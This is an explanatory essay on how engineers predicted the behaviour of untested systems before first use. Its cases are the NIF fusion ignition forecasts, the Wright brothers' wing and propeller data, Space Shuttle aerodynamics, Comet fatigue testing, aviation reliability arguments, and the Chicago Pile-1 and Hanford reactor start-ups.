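- Material from the capsule mixed into the fuel and cooled it. The designers wanted the capsule to implode at 370 kilometres a second, but above 300 the mixing grew sharply and the output fell. At 300, each gram carries a third less energy of motion than at 370.
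- The implosion was lopsided, with more fuel piled up at the poles than elsewhere.

According to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*, the government's own report after the campaign added that measured properties of the materials disagreed with the models.

Researchers later used simulations to work out how much damage each flaw could have done. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces results from Clark and colleagues' 2016 study of the March 2012 shot. The table shows the neutron counts converted into energy.

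| What the simulation included | Fusion energy (kilojoules) |
|---|---|
| A perfectly smooth and symmetrical implosion | 93 |
| Uneven X-rays only | 11 |
| The thin membrane that held the capsule in place, only | 6.2 |
| All the known flaws, in two dimensions | 3.1 |
| All the known flaws, in three dimensions | 1.7 |
| Measured | 1.2 |

The full simulation comes within a factor of 1.4 of the measurement, whereas the simulation of a perfect implosion is too high by a factor of almost 80. The physics in the codes was therefore mostly adequate once the simulation included the flaws. But Clark's group already knew the experimental result when it ran these simulations. The most damaging single flaw in the table is the membrane, which Crandall had not mentioned in his summary of suspected causes.

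The feedback was poor partly because NIF had begun with almost none of its instruments. About half of the three-year campaign was spent installing and checking equipment, according to the *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*.

The reviewers predicted better than the codes. None of them thought ignition likely before the end of 2012, and they were right. Several hoped for it within a few years, but it took ten years.

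Stephen Bodner, who had run a rival laser fusion programme for the US Navy, had been a critic for longer. In 1995 he predicted that NIF's intense beams would make the hot gas unstable and that unpredictable magnetic fields would form, preventing a symmetrical implosion. When an official report in 2016 doubted that NIF would ignite, the American Institute of Physics quoted him as saying that it had taken 21 years and many billions of dollars to vindicate him. He was right that the implosions would be less symmetrical than the laboratory hoped, but wrong about feasibility, because NIF achieved ignition in 2022.

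### The shot of December 2022

After the campaign, Livermore's physicists set ignition aside and tried gentler implosions, whose results were closer to their predictions. They changed the laser pulse, replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones and made the capsules larger. In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser light. They repeated the shot several times with the same design, but none of the repeats released as much energy.

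The repeats were disappointing as fusion experiments but very useful to the forecasters. Kustowski and colleagues describe how the forecasters used them:

1. They ran about 30,000 simulations with different flaws, such as lopsidedness, mixing and mistimed shocks. They trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to imitate the results. This gave them a fast substitute for a code that would have been far too slow to run a million times.
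2. For the August 2021 shot and each repeat, they searched for the combinations of flaws that would reproduce the measurements.
3. They combined these into an estimate of how the flaws vary from shot to shot.
4. For the new design, which used 2.05 megajoules of laser light and a slightly thicker capsule, they ran a few dozen more simulations and adjusted the network to fit them.
5. They put the flaws from the earlier shots into the adjusted network, which gave a spread of possible energies. The share of that spread above 2.05 megajoules was the probability of ignition.

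The method learned from the gap between simulation and experiment. Nobody had to explain fully why a capsule had gone wrong, as long as the next one was likely to go wrong in similar ways. Brian Spears, who led the work, had warned that September, in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cognitive Simulation* (2022), that the simulations represented the experiments imperfectly.

On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15. The team had shown its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days earlier, but published accounts of the forecast give different probabilities.

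| Account | December 2022 shot | August 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's 2023 article | 50.2% | 17.3% |
| Kustowski and colleagues, November 2023 | 48% | 7% |
| Paper in *Science*, August 2025 | 74% | not given here |

The first row comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. The 74% comes from Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. In that article Kelli Humbird, one of the forecasters, explained that later changes to the model's physics had raised its figure from about 50% to about 70%. So the team seems to have given its leaders a figure of about 50% before the shot, and the 74% probably reflects what it learned afterwards.

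A forecast of 50% gets the same Brier score whatever happens, so the yes-or-no result could not show whether it was any good. The predicted range of energies was a better test. Spears recalled that the measured energy fell near the top of the range that held half of the model's probability. Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model", and that the team hoped to repeat the exercise in 2023. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots at the same laser energy agreed with the predictions, though this is the team's own assessment.

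Livermore had sophisticated codes in both 2012 and 2022. In the first campaign it used them on a laser fifteen times as powerful as its predecessor, and physicists had no measurements of anything similar to correct them with. For the December 2022 forecast they had several shots from the previous year, and the new design used only 8% more laser energy. Even when the codes were badly wrong about the energy, they helped physicists work out which flaws mattered and choose the thicker capsule. But their predictions were reliable only after physicists had measured their errors in recent experiments. Even then, individual shots varied a lot. In April 2025 NIF released a record 8.6 megajoules with a design that had earlier given 5. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better capsule and more accurate laser delivery.

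Like the 2022 forecast, warhead predictions stay close to tested designs, but the last full-system tests were more than thirty years ago. The age of the data matters less than it might seem, because the physical laws governing a warhead's explosion have not changed since 1992. However, the materials in the warheads have aged, and many of the people who knew how to interpret the data have retired.

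NIF now supplies some new measurements. In October 2025 the laboratory exposed plutonium samples from an old warhead part and a newly made one to a burst of neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot, to see whether the samples would survive conditions like those near a nuclear explosion. The samples weighed grams, so the experiment could test the plutonium but not a complete warhead.

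## Aircraft and the Space Shuttle before first flight

Aircraft designers, unlike bomb designers, can put a small copy of the machine in a stream of air and measure the forces on it. The measurements are useful only if the designers know how forces on the copy relate to those on the real machine. They have usually known this well, but some of their mistakes were serious.

### The Wright brothers' numbers

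Wilbur and Orville Wright designed their first gliders from published figures. To calculate lift, they multiplied the wing's area, the square of the airspeed, a lift coefficient for the wing's shape and angle, and the Smeaton coefficient. The Smeaton coefficient is the force, in pounds, that a wind of one mile an hour exerts on a flat plate of one square foot. Its value, 0.005, came from John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century English engineer who had studied windmills. The lift coefficients came from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

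According to NASA's *1901 bicycle tests*, the Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced a third of the lift they had calculated. Their own measurements suggested a Smeaton coefficient of about 0.0033. Using that value would cut the predicted lift by a third, but the glider still produced only half the corrected prediction. A better constant was already in circulation. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1901) expressed interest in the engineer's statement that 0.005 was the figure from experimenters working in natural wind and 0.003 the figure from those working in still air.

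The brothers then built a wind tunnel from an old grinder and scraps of wood, with balances made from hacksaw blades and wire. The lift balance compared the force on a model wing with the force on flat plates in the same airstream, so they needed neither the exact wind speed nor Smeaton's constant. As *Kitty Hawk in a Box* recounts, they discovered by mid-December 1901 that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct. But Lilienthal had measured a wing more than six times as long as it was wide, and the wing of the 1901 glider was only about three times as long. The brothers had used an inaccurate constant and had applied good data outside the range in which it had been validated.

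According to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, the Wrights were the first to check laboratory data on wings against an aircraft in flight. That check exposed the error, and their wind tunnel then gave them data for their next design.

The propellers were harder because the brothers had to develop their own theory. Wilbur realised that a propeller blade is a wing travelling along a spiral, so the tunnel data on wings applied to it too. According to an editor's note to another letter by Wright, the brothers combined those data with the figure 0.0033 to predict the propellers' performance and the power the 1903 aircraft would need.

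*1903 Wright Propellers* gives the requirement as 90 pounds of thrust at 24 miles an hour, which is 5.8 horsepower of useful power. If the propellers turned 66% of the power they received into thrust, and the chains driving them lost about 5%, the engine had to supply about 9 horsepower, and the Wrights' engine gave about 12.

*Propellers R Us* reports that the Wright brothers' propellers were 66% efficient, within 1% of what the brothers had predicted. Such close agreement is doubtful, because they had no instruments to measure thrust in flight. They measured it on the ground instead, according to *The alleged Thrust/HP obtained by the Wright brothers in 1903 is enormous*, a forum post that draws on their notebooks. In November and December 1903 they ran the engine in a shed while one wingtip pulled on a line attached to a bag of sand and a grocer's scale. The two propellers together produced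 132 to 136 pounds of thrust.

A propeller spinning in place meets the air at a different angle from one moving forward, so this figure does not give the thrust in flight. A modern estimate published by the University of Houston puts the efficiency at about 73% and the thrust at just over 100 pounds at 30 miles an hour. If that is right, the brothers underestimated their propellers by about a tenth. They had still correctly predicted, before carving a full-size propeller, that it would produce enough thrust to keep the aircraft in the air.

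### What designers know, and how they find out

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, asked what such predictions draw on. Vincenti (1990), in *What engineers know and how they know it*, sorted design knowledge into six categories:

- **Fundamental design concepts** include how a device works and its normal layout, such as an aeroplane with its tail at the back.
- **Criteria and specifications** turn a vague aim into numbers. American engineers spent the years from 1918 to 1943 turning pilots' opinions about which aircraft "handled well" into requirements that a designer could meet.
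- **Theoretical tools** range from the laws of mechanics to rough formulas that work for one kind of device.
- **Quantitative data** include the strength of an alloy or the lift of a wing section.
- **Practical considerations** are things that people learn on the job, such as how much room a worker needs to drive a rivet.
- **Design instrumentalities** are the procedures, habits of thought and judgement with which designers go about their work.

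A physicist who has never seen an aircraft could supply some of the theoretical tools for designing one. Most of the other knowledge a designer needs comes from earlier devices, so someone who designs a new kind of machine has to do without much of it or find a way to produce it.

The propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford from 1916 to 1926 show one way to gain expertise before first flight. The theory of the time treated each slice of a blade as a separate wing in undisturbed air. But a turning propeller pulls air towards itself and sets it spinning, so each slice works in air that the whole propeller has disturbed. Durand and Lesley therefore relied on measurements. Painter (2023) explains in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* that they systematically varied the features that define a blade's shape, the speed of the airstream and the speed of rotation.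 When they changed the angle of the blades and kept the rest of the shape the same, any difference in performance had to come from the angle.

Designers could look up the resulting curves and interpolate between them without knowing why one blade was better than another, but the curves applied only to propellers similar to those tested. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, a later talk by Vincenti (2001), describes a related use of experiment, in which research engineers find out how far designers can rely on an imperfect theory.

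### From a small model to the full size

A small model is informative if air flows around it in the same pattern as around the full-size version. For a propeller of a given shape, the flow pattern depends mainly on how many diameters the propeller moves forward in one turn. This number is V ÷ (nD), where V is the forward speed, n is the number of turns per second and D is the diameter. When it is the same for the model and the full-size propeller, thrust is proportional to n²D⁴ in air of the same density.

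Suppose a designer wants to know the thrust of a propeller nine feet across, turning 20 times a second on an airplane flying at 90 miles an hour. She can test a three-foot model turning 40 times a second in a 60-mile-an-hour wind. The full-size propeller will then produce about 20 times the model's thrust, since (20 ÷ 40)² × (9 ÷ 3)⁴ is about 20. If the model pulls with 20 pounds, she expects the full-size propeller to pull with about 400.

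The rule is only approximate, because it ignores the air's viscosity, or stickiness. The Reynolds number, which is density times speed times length, divided by viscosity, describes the balance between the air's momentum and its stickiness. In the same air, a model one-twentieth of full size needs twenty times the airspeed to match the full-size aircraft's Reynolds number. To imitate an aircraft landing at 150 miles an hour, a tunnel would have to blow at 3,000, which is faster than sound, and the flow would be completely different. Engineers also have to match the Mach number, which is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. They can compress or cool the air in the tunnel, or accept a mismatch in the Reynolds number and correct for it. In 1924 Lesley measured full-size propellers on an aircraft in flight. They were about as efficient as the model tests had suggested, but gave 6 to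 10% more thrust and took 6 to 10% more power.

A correction is reliable only if the mismatch changes the size of a force and not the pattern of the flow. Small models of the Space Shuttle at low speed showed almost no change in its directional stability (its tendency to point into the wind) as its nose rose, but a test at nearly the full Reynolds number showed that the stability fell.

### The Shuttle's first flight

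Test pilots normally test a new aircraft gradually, flying a little faster or higher each time. This was impossible with the Shuttle. Once launched, the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, had to reach orbit and then glide back through every speed from Mach 27 to landing. In 1977 pilots had landed a test orbiter released from the back of a Boeing 747, but that covered only low speeds. NASA nevertheless decided to put two astronauts on the first orbital flight, in April 1981.

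Before the Space Shuttle's first flight, engineers ran about 46,000 hours of wind-tunnel tests on 101 models, according to Young, Underwood and colleagues in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*. The engineers also put two kinds of error band, called tolerances and variations, around each predicted force.

Tolerances were the smallest errors anyone should expect. The engineers estimated them by repeating tests with different models, tunnels and teams and looking at how far the results differed. Variations were the largest errors they thought reasonable. They estimated these by comparing old predictions with flight measurements for earlier aircraft of a similar shape. Those measurements stopped at Mach 3, so for higher speeds they usually set the variations at 1.5 times the tolerances. They then simulated the flight with forces at the limits of these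 error ranges, and chose the orbiter's balance point and control settings to leave the largest margins.

The tests were still producing surprises fifteen months before launch. In January 1980 researchers at NASA's Langley centre found that near Mach 6 the orbiter's stability changed sharply when its nose pointed as little as half a degree to one side. Earlier tests had varied this angle in steps of at least one degree, and mostly two. Simulations showed that the orbiter could lose control if it reversed its bank at that speed, so NASA changed the route to avoid the manoeuvre.

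The table compares some predictions with results from the first four flights, as Young and colleagues report them.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratio of lift to drag, above the speed of sound | Within the variations |
| Ratio of lift to drag, below the speed of sound | 5 to 10% higher than predicted |
| Effect of the rudder | Close to the prediction |
| Sideways swing in the first banking turn of the first flight | Up to 4 degrees, against a prediction of 1 |
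| Point where the air's force acts, Mach 3 to 10 | Within the variations |
| Point where the air's force acts, above Mach 10 | Well outside the variations |

The last of these errors was the most worrying. At the highest speeds the air's force acted up to 0.7% of the orbiter's length farther forward than predicted. That is only nine inches on a 107-foot vehicle, but it pushed the nose up. To hold the nose down, the body flap, a hinged panel under the engines at the back, had to tilt down roughly 15 degrees, about twice as far as predicted.

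The cause was heat. An orbiter entering the atmosphere compresses the air in front of it, heating that air to thousands of degrees, and oxygen and nitrogen molecules vibrate and break apart. This absorbs energy and changes the pressure on the orbiter, mainly by lowering it towards the rear of the belly. Engineers call these real-gas effects. The wind tunnels could reach high Mach numbers, but their air was not this hot.

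Researchers took years to separate this cause from others. Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, list Mach number, friction and real-gas effects as possible causes, and ask whether each changed the force on the body or the effectiveness of the flap. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) attributes the anomaly to real-gas chemistry. Its calculations matched the flap's position in flight to within 10%, although that position was already known when they were made.

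In 1974 the engineers calculated that real-gas effects would push the nose up, but they did not trust the computer codes of the time enough to change the prediction. Instead they widened the error band on the nose-up side, though not by enough. The tolerances could not have revealed the error, since every tunnel had the same defect. In one set of repeated tests near the speed of sound, the measured pitching force, in the engineers' units, varied by about 0.006 from tunnel to tunnel, while the error on the first flight was about 0.03. Agreement between tunnels showed that the engineers could repeat their measurements, but it could not show whether air in a tunnel behaves like air at Mach 20.

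The crew survived because the orbiter had more control than it was predicted to need. The flap could tilt down about 22 degrees, so the error used up about half of its spare travel. The designers had added the flap to shield the engines from heat, and later made it the main means of balancing the orbiter. They had also kept some movement of the elevons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, in reserve. The flight computers measured the orbiter's motion and moved the controls until it balanced, so they didn't need a correct prediction. If the air's force had acted another nine inches forward, the flap would have been close to its limit, leaving the astronauts little except the elevons.

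### The Comet's misleading test

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, went into service in 1952. It cruised so high that its makers had to pressurise the cabin far more strongly than usual, and each flight stretched the metal skin and let it relax again. Metal stretched repeatedly can crack under a load it would easily bear once, a process called fatigue. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing everyone on board.

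De Havilland had tested for both kinds of failure. It first loaded a front section of the cabin about 30 times to between P and 2P, where P is the difference between the pressure inside and outside the cabin in normal flight, and 2,000 times to slightly more than P. A letter in *Readers letters*, published by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, quotes these figures from the accident report. The same section then survived another 16,000 cycles at P. The two Comets that broke up over the Mediterranean had made about 1,290 and 900 flights.

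The strength test had spoiled the fatigue test. Stress concentrates at corners and rivet holes, and the strength test, at nearly twice the normal pressure, permanently stretched the metal there. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched spots. In every later cycle the cabin pressure had to overcome that squeeze before it could pull the metal apart, so cracks grew much more slowly than in a Comet that carried passengers.

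At Farnborough, government scientists put a Comet that had already been in service in a water tank and pumped water in and out of its cabin. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would not blow the cabin to pieces. Plane & Pilot's *The Mystery* reports that the fuselage failed after just over 3,000 cycles. Press Association's *Comet Inquiry* (1954) reports that the cabin in the tank had lasted the equivalent of about 9,000 flying hours, while the Comet that crashed near Naples had flown about 2,700. Even this test was somewhat misleading, because fatigue lives vary widely between aircraft of the same design, and one aircraft's life is a poor guide to the shortest life in a fleet.

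Fatigue was already known. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing *No Highway*, Nevil Shute's novel about an airliner doomed to crash because of fatigue. De Havilland believed that a cabin strong enough to pass the static test would resist fatigue. The inquiry accepted that this was reasonable "in the then state of knowledge", according to a copy of its findings in the forum post *Please read the accident report*. British rules were then changed to require makers to carry out the fatigue test on a complete cabin that they had not already used for a strength test, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*.

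### Why no test can show one failure in a billion hours

John Downer, who studies technology and society at the University of Bristol, thinks such mistakes are unavoidable. He calls them rational accidents because they result from beliefs that were reasonable but wrong. Regulators want each critical system on an airliner to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing catastrophically per hour of flight. Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that no test or model could show that a system meets this standard.

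If a system fails at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e raised to the power −rT. To be 95% confident that r is below one in a billion, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. So T must be a billion times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3 billion hours, which would take one aircraft flying day and night roughly 340,000 years. Downer's figure of 114,000 years is the time one aircraft would take to fly a billion hours, but a system that fails once in a billion hours on average would have a 37% chance of flying that long without failing.

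| What is flying | Hours flown each year | Years to reach 3 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft, without stopping | 8,766 | 340,000 |
| 100 test aircraft, without stopping | 0.88 million | 3,400 |
| 1,000 airliners, 10 hours a day | 3.65 million | 820 |
| 10,000 airliners, 10 hours a day | 36.5 million | 82 |

A single failure during the run would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

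Engineers get round this by using duplicates. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in an hour, about 30,000 hours of testing can show it, which takes 50 test rigs less than a month. If either of two such parts can do the job and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of failures come from a cause that disables both parts, such as a flock of birds or a shared software fault, the pair fails about once in a million hours. Testing the parts separately doesn't measure that 1%, and measuring it directly would require the very long test that the duplicates were meant to avoid.

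Yet airliners have turned out to be about as safe as the calculations say. Downer, in *Rational Accidents* (2024), argues that regulators learn a new airliner's reliability not so much from tests as from how often earlier airliners failed, after checking that the new one is not very different. Manufacturers change their designs slowly and investigate every crash, so their knowledge accumulates. They left fly-by-wire controls, in which electrical signals replace cables, and new composite materials to military aircraft for decades before putting them into airliners. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer adds that for each further nine in a reliability figure such as 99.999%, engineers must understand conditions ten times rarer.

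Concorde is Downer's example of what happens when designers abandon the familiar pattern. Only 14 of these supersonic airliners entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000, which he considers a much worse record than that of ordinary jets. But one crash is weak evidence, because it is statistically compatible with a true crash rate anywhere between one in 9,000 flights and one in 2 million. The safer end of that range would be respectable for an ordinary jet of the time.

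An engineer who certifies airliners could reply that nobody presents the one-in-a-billion figure as a test result. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted system failures to cause fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours, assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 ways to fail fatally, and divided the allowed risk equally among them. Checking the overall target takes only 30 million flight hours, which 1,000 airliners fly in about eight years, and airliners have met it.

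Certification also relies on material tests and design rules, as well as on multiplying small probabilities. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how manufacturers test samples of a new material from many batches for strength, fatigue, corrosion and the speed at which cracks spread. Under the rules, no single failure may destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is. Since the 1970s designers have also had to assume that cracks are present and show that the structure will hold until an inspector finds them. This protects passengers even when the fatigue calculation is wrong, just as the Shuttle's spare flap travel protected its crew. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list, the system safety specialist Peter Ladkin writes that "wings don't come off commercial aircraft nowadays" and credits the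 post-war effort against single structural failures.

This is a good answer for structures, where engineers know the main ways metal fails and can design for the worst. It is weaker for failures that nobody has listed. It also does not refute most of Downer's argument, since engineers learned which cracks to assume and which failures to rule out largely from accidents such as the Comet's. He thinks the argument is even more serious for nuclear reactors, whose risk estimates rely on the same methods but lack a comparable service record.

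His account has a difficulty too, because somebody has to judge whether a new aircraft is similar enough to an old one. The Boeing 737 MAX was the latest version of an airliner that had been in service since 1968. Boeing gave it a new control function that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and in 2018 and 2019 two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The rule against single failures would have stopped this design if Boeing had classed a malfunction of the new function as potentially catastrophic. Boeing classed it as less severe because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, an assumption that decades of flying earlier 737s had not tested.

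## Nuclear reactors before start-up

The builders of the first nuclear reactor could measure how close it was to running as they stacked its bricks. In December 1942 this let them predict the start of the chain reaction to within about one layer. Less than two years later, the first large reactor stopped within hours of reaching power because of an effect its designers had considered but thought almost impossible. It recovered because it had room for more fuel than the original design required. Predicting how often reactors will melt has been much harder, and early estimates differed by factors of billions.

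### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's group built Chicago Pile-1 in a university squash court by stacking graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium. Graphite slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily. A pile's reproduction factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron would lead to if the pile were so large that none escaped. A pile can run only if k is above 1 and the pile is big enough. The higher k is, the smaller the pile can be.

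The physicists measured k in thirty piles that were too small to run, according to a Nuclear Museum account. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes the ones that tested the final materials. Each was a block about 8 feet square and 10 feet high, with neutron sources near the bottom. To measure the neutrons at several heights, the group used foils of indium, a metal that becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons. Far enough above the sources, the number of neutrons fell by the same proportion with each equal step upwards. This number fell more slowly when the uranium produced more new neutrons.

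If b is the distance over which the number falls by a factor of about 2.7, a is the effective width of the block, and L is a measure of how far a neutron travels before something absorbs it, then

k = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²).

Measurements on one block of uranium oxide and ordinary graphite (a = 256.9 cm, b = 62.74 cm, L² = 712 cm²) gave a k of about 1.032. Purer graphite raised k to 1.039, and uranium metal in the purer graphite gave about 1.07. The group had only about six tons of metal, so they put it in the middle of the pile and used oxide for the rest.

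Fermi's average of these results, which gave most weight to the materials near the centre, implied that the pile would run once its effective radius reached about 367 centimetres. It ran at about 355. The value of k estimated from the small piles was only 0.003 or 0.004 too low.

The designers had also left generous margins. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The group had built it inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that they could pump out the air if the pile would not run otherwise, but this proved unnecessary.

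The error was dangerous because the pile would start sooner than the calculation implied. The group therefore made a second prediction from measurements of the growing pile. Uranium gives off a few neutrons without any outside source. Each night the physicists left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured its activity, A. If k had been exactly 1, A would have grown in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, R, and R²/A would have stayed constant. Since k was higher, A grew faster and R²/A fell. It would reach zero when the reaction could sustain itself.

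The table gives some of Fermi's measurements. The last column shows what someone would have predicted at each stage by drawing a straight line through the measurements in that row and the row above.

| Layers built | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi's own curve reached zero at about the 56th layer. The straight-line predictions were all slightly too low, which was safe because anyone who trusted them would have become careful too early. They became more accurate as the pile neared the 56th layer, and the last one was made only two layers ahead.

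On 1 December the group added the 57th and last layer. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* recounts that Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, who led the construction, took measurements that evening and were certain that the pile would run when they withdrew the control rods. It ran the next day. With every neutron absorber removed, the neutron count doubled about once a minute, slowly enough for a person to control by hand. The rise was this slow because a small share of the neutrons from fission come out late. Fermi's group let the power rise to about half a watt, and ten days later to 200 watts.

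### The shutdown at Hanford

The chemical company DuPont built the B Reactor at Hanford to make plutonium. The reactor's design power was 250 megawatts, more than a million times the highest power of the Chicago pile. Its chain reaction started on 26 September 1944, according to the National Park Service's *Hanford*. Bankoff, an engineer who took part in the start-up, says in a letter, *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (2004), that the calculated amount of fuel needed to start the reactor was nearly correct.

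But at high power the reactor's output soon began to fall. The operators kept withdrawing the control rods to sustain the reaction, but once the rods were fully out, the reactor stopped. Some hours later it recovered by itself, ran for a while and stopped again.

The physicist John Wheeler suspected a fission product, one of the new nuclei that form when uranium splits. He reasoned from the timing that one nucleus was slowly decaying into a second, which absorbed neutrons. In Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked on the reactor's physics, recalled that Wheeler picked three candidate pairs. Three small teams calculated how each pair would behave. Iodine-135 and xenon-135 matched the readings. Half of the iodine decays in under seven hours, and half of the xenon in about nine. When the reactor stopped, the xenon gradually decayed, and the reaction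 could start again.

Wheeler had worried about this sort of effect beforehand. According to Babcock, he had calculated that a fission product's cross section for absorbing neutrons must not exceed about 150,000 barns. The largest anyone had measured was about 50,000 barns, but xenon-135's turned out to be about 3.5 million.

The Chicago pile could not have revealed the problem, because at 200 watts it made hardly any xenon. A larger reactor at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, might have. Babcock and Wheeler went there to look for changes in the reaction when the operators started and stopped the reactor, but nobody had calibrated the instruments well enough. Babcock considered insisting on better measurements, then decided not to antagonise people whose help he needed. He said decades later that he still didn't know if that had been right.

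Xenon can remove only a limited share of the neutrons while a reactor runs steadily, however large its cross section is. Every 100 fissions release about 240 neutrons and lead to roughly 6.5 xenon-135 nuclei, each of which can absorb one neutron before it becomes a harmless kind of xenon. The loss therefore cannot exceed about 2.7%. It is smaller at low power, when more of the xenon decays before a neutron reaches it. Babcock put the spare reactivity of such a reactor (its surplus of neutrons over what the reaction needs) at about 2% in total, so xenon could use up nearly all of it.

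### Who ordered the extra channels

The first design had 1,500 channels for fuel and cooling water. DuPont built 2,004, and when the operators loaded most of the extra ones, the reactor ran. The people involved later gave different reasons for the increase:

- Wheeler, in Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, credited the DuPont engineer George Graves. He said that Graves had questioned him about everything that might go wrong and wanted spare capacity in case any of it did.
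- Babcock, who argued for the change alongside Graves, remembered a duller reason. Builders kept adding instrument holes, bigger safety rods and slightly thicker tubes, and all of these absorbed neutrons.
- Bankoff credited another DuPont engineer, Hood Worthington, who added a third to the capacity because chemical engineers normally did.
- Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, a reply to Bankoff by one of the original designers, explained that the figure of 1,500 came from a shortage of uranium, which had eased by the time DuPont took over. He had heard that Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004.

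These accounts are compatible, since several people could have wanted the same channels for different reasons. Graves and Babcock wanted a reserve of neutrons, though they did not know what would use it up, so it is too simple to say that DuPont added the channels without knowing what they were for.

The reserve of extra channels worked because construction changes, impure graphite and xenon all reduce the number of neutrons, so one margin covered all three. The 15-megaton safety limit for Castle Bravo worked in the same way. Extra channels could not have helped with a different kind of problem, such as a tube corroding and leaking.

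The margin was barely large enough. Bankoff recalled that the reactor settled at a steady power with about 1,950 channels in use, which left about 50 unused. He thought a reactor with a smaller core might have been useless. Babcock thought it would still have run, but at lower power, making perhaps 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250 until neutrons had burned away some of the other impurities.

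DuPont also had to decide early. Manufacturers had nearly finished the blocks that shielded workers from radiation, and drilling the extra holes was practical only before the blocks left the factory. Babcock and Graves made their case on a Saturday afternoon, and the company agreed a few days later to accept a delay of about a week. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious.

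### Rickover's paper reactors

Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, thought that people who only drew reactors tended to miss practical problems. *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors* (Rickover, 1953), an editorial for a technical journal, contrasts "academic" reactors with practical ones. It describes an academic reactor as simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build, with little development needed and nobody building it. A practical reactor is large, heavy, complicated, expensive and behind schedule, and needs an immense amount of work on items that look trivial, especially corrosion.

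Rickover thought academic reactor designers differed from reactor builders because they did not have to live with their mistakes. They could erase an error on paper, while someone building a reactor "wears the mistake around his neck". They could also dismiss unsolved problems as "mere technical details", and they spoke confidently because they did not know about the difficulties. The people who did know, he wrote, "speak less and worry more", so officials who wanted advice heard mostly from the academics.

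He gave no figures and named no reactors, and he was hardly neutral, since he built practical reactors himself. But the experience at Hanford supports his view, because its designers faced problems that would not have appeared in a calculation of the chain reaction. The aluminium tubes that held the fuel had ribs along the bottom. Bankoff explained that ribs of pure aluminium would have stuck to the aluminium-clad fuel after months in flowing water, preventing operators from pushing the fuel out safely. The ribs had to be made of a different alloy. The only machine in the world long enough to make the tubes was busy with wing parts for bombers, so the designers had to persuade the manufacturer to interrupt that work.

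Details left out of a drawing also tend to affect the result in the same direction. Nearly everything the builders added at Hanford absorbed neutrons, and none of it supplied any. The omissions in a paper reactor are therefore unlikely to cancel out, and a designer who calculates only the main parts should expect the real reactor to perform worse. Rickover's complaint does not undermine claims of feasibility, though. Fermi's group used measurements on piles of brick to prove that a chain reaction would work, and later practical reactors relied on that proof.

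### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating its fuel, which can melt without cooling. By the early 1970s no commercial reactor in the United States had suffered such an accident, so there were no past cases from which to estimate how often one would happen.

Earlier estimates had differed widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), a history by the regulator's own historian, describes two from the mid-1960s. One suggested that a major accident could happen as often as once in 500 years of operation. The other put the chance somewhere between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. A few years later, General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when it needed to was below one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.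 An adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission called the company's figure "nonsense".

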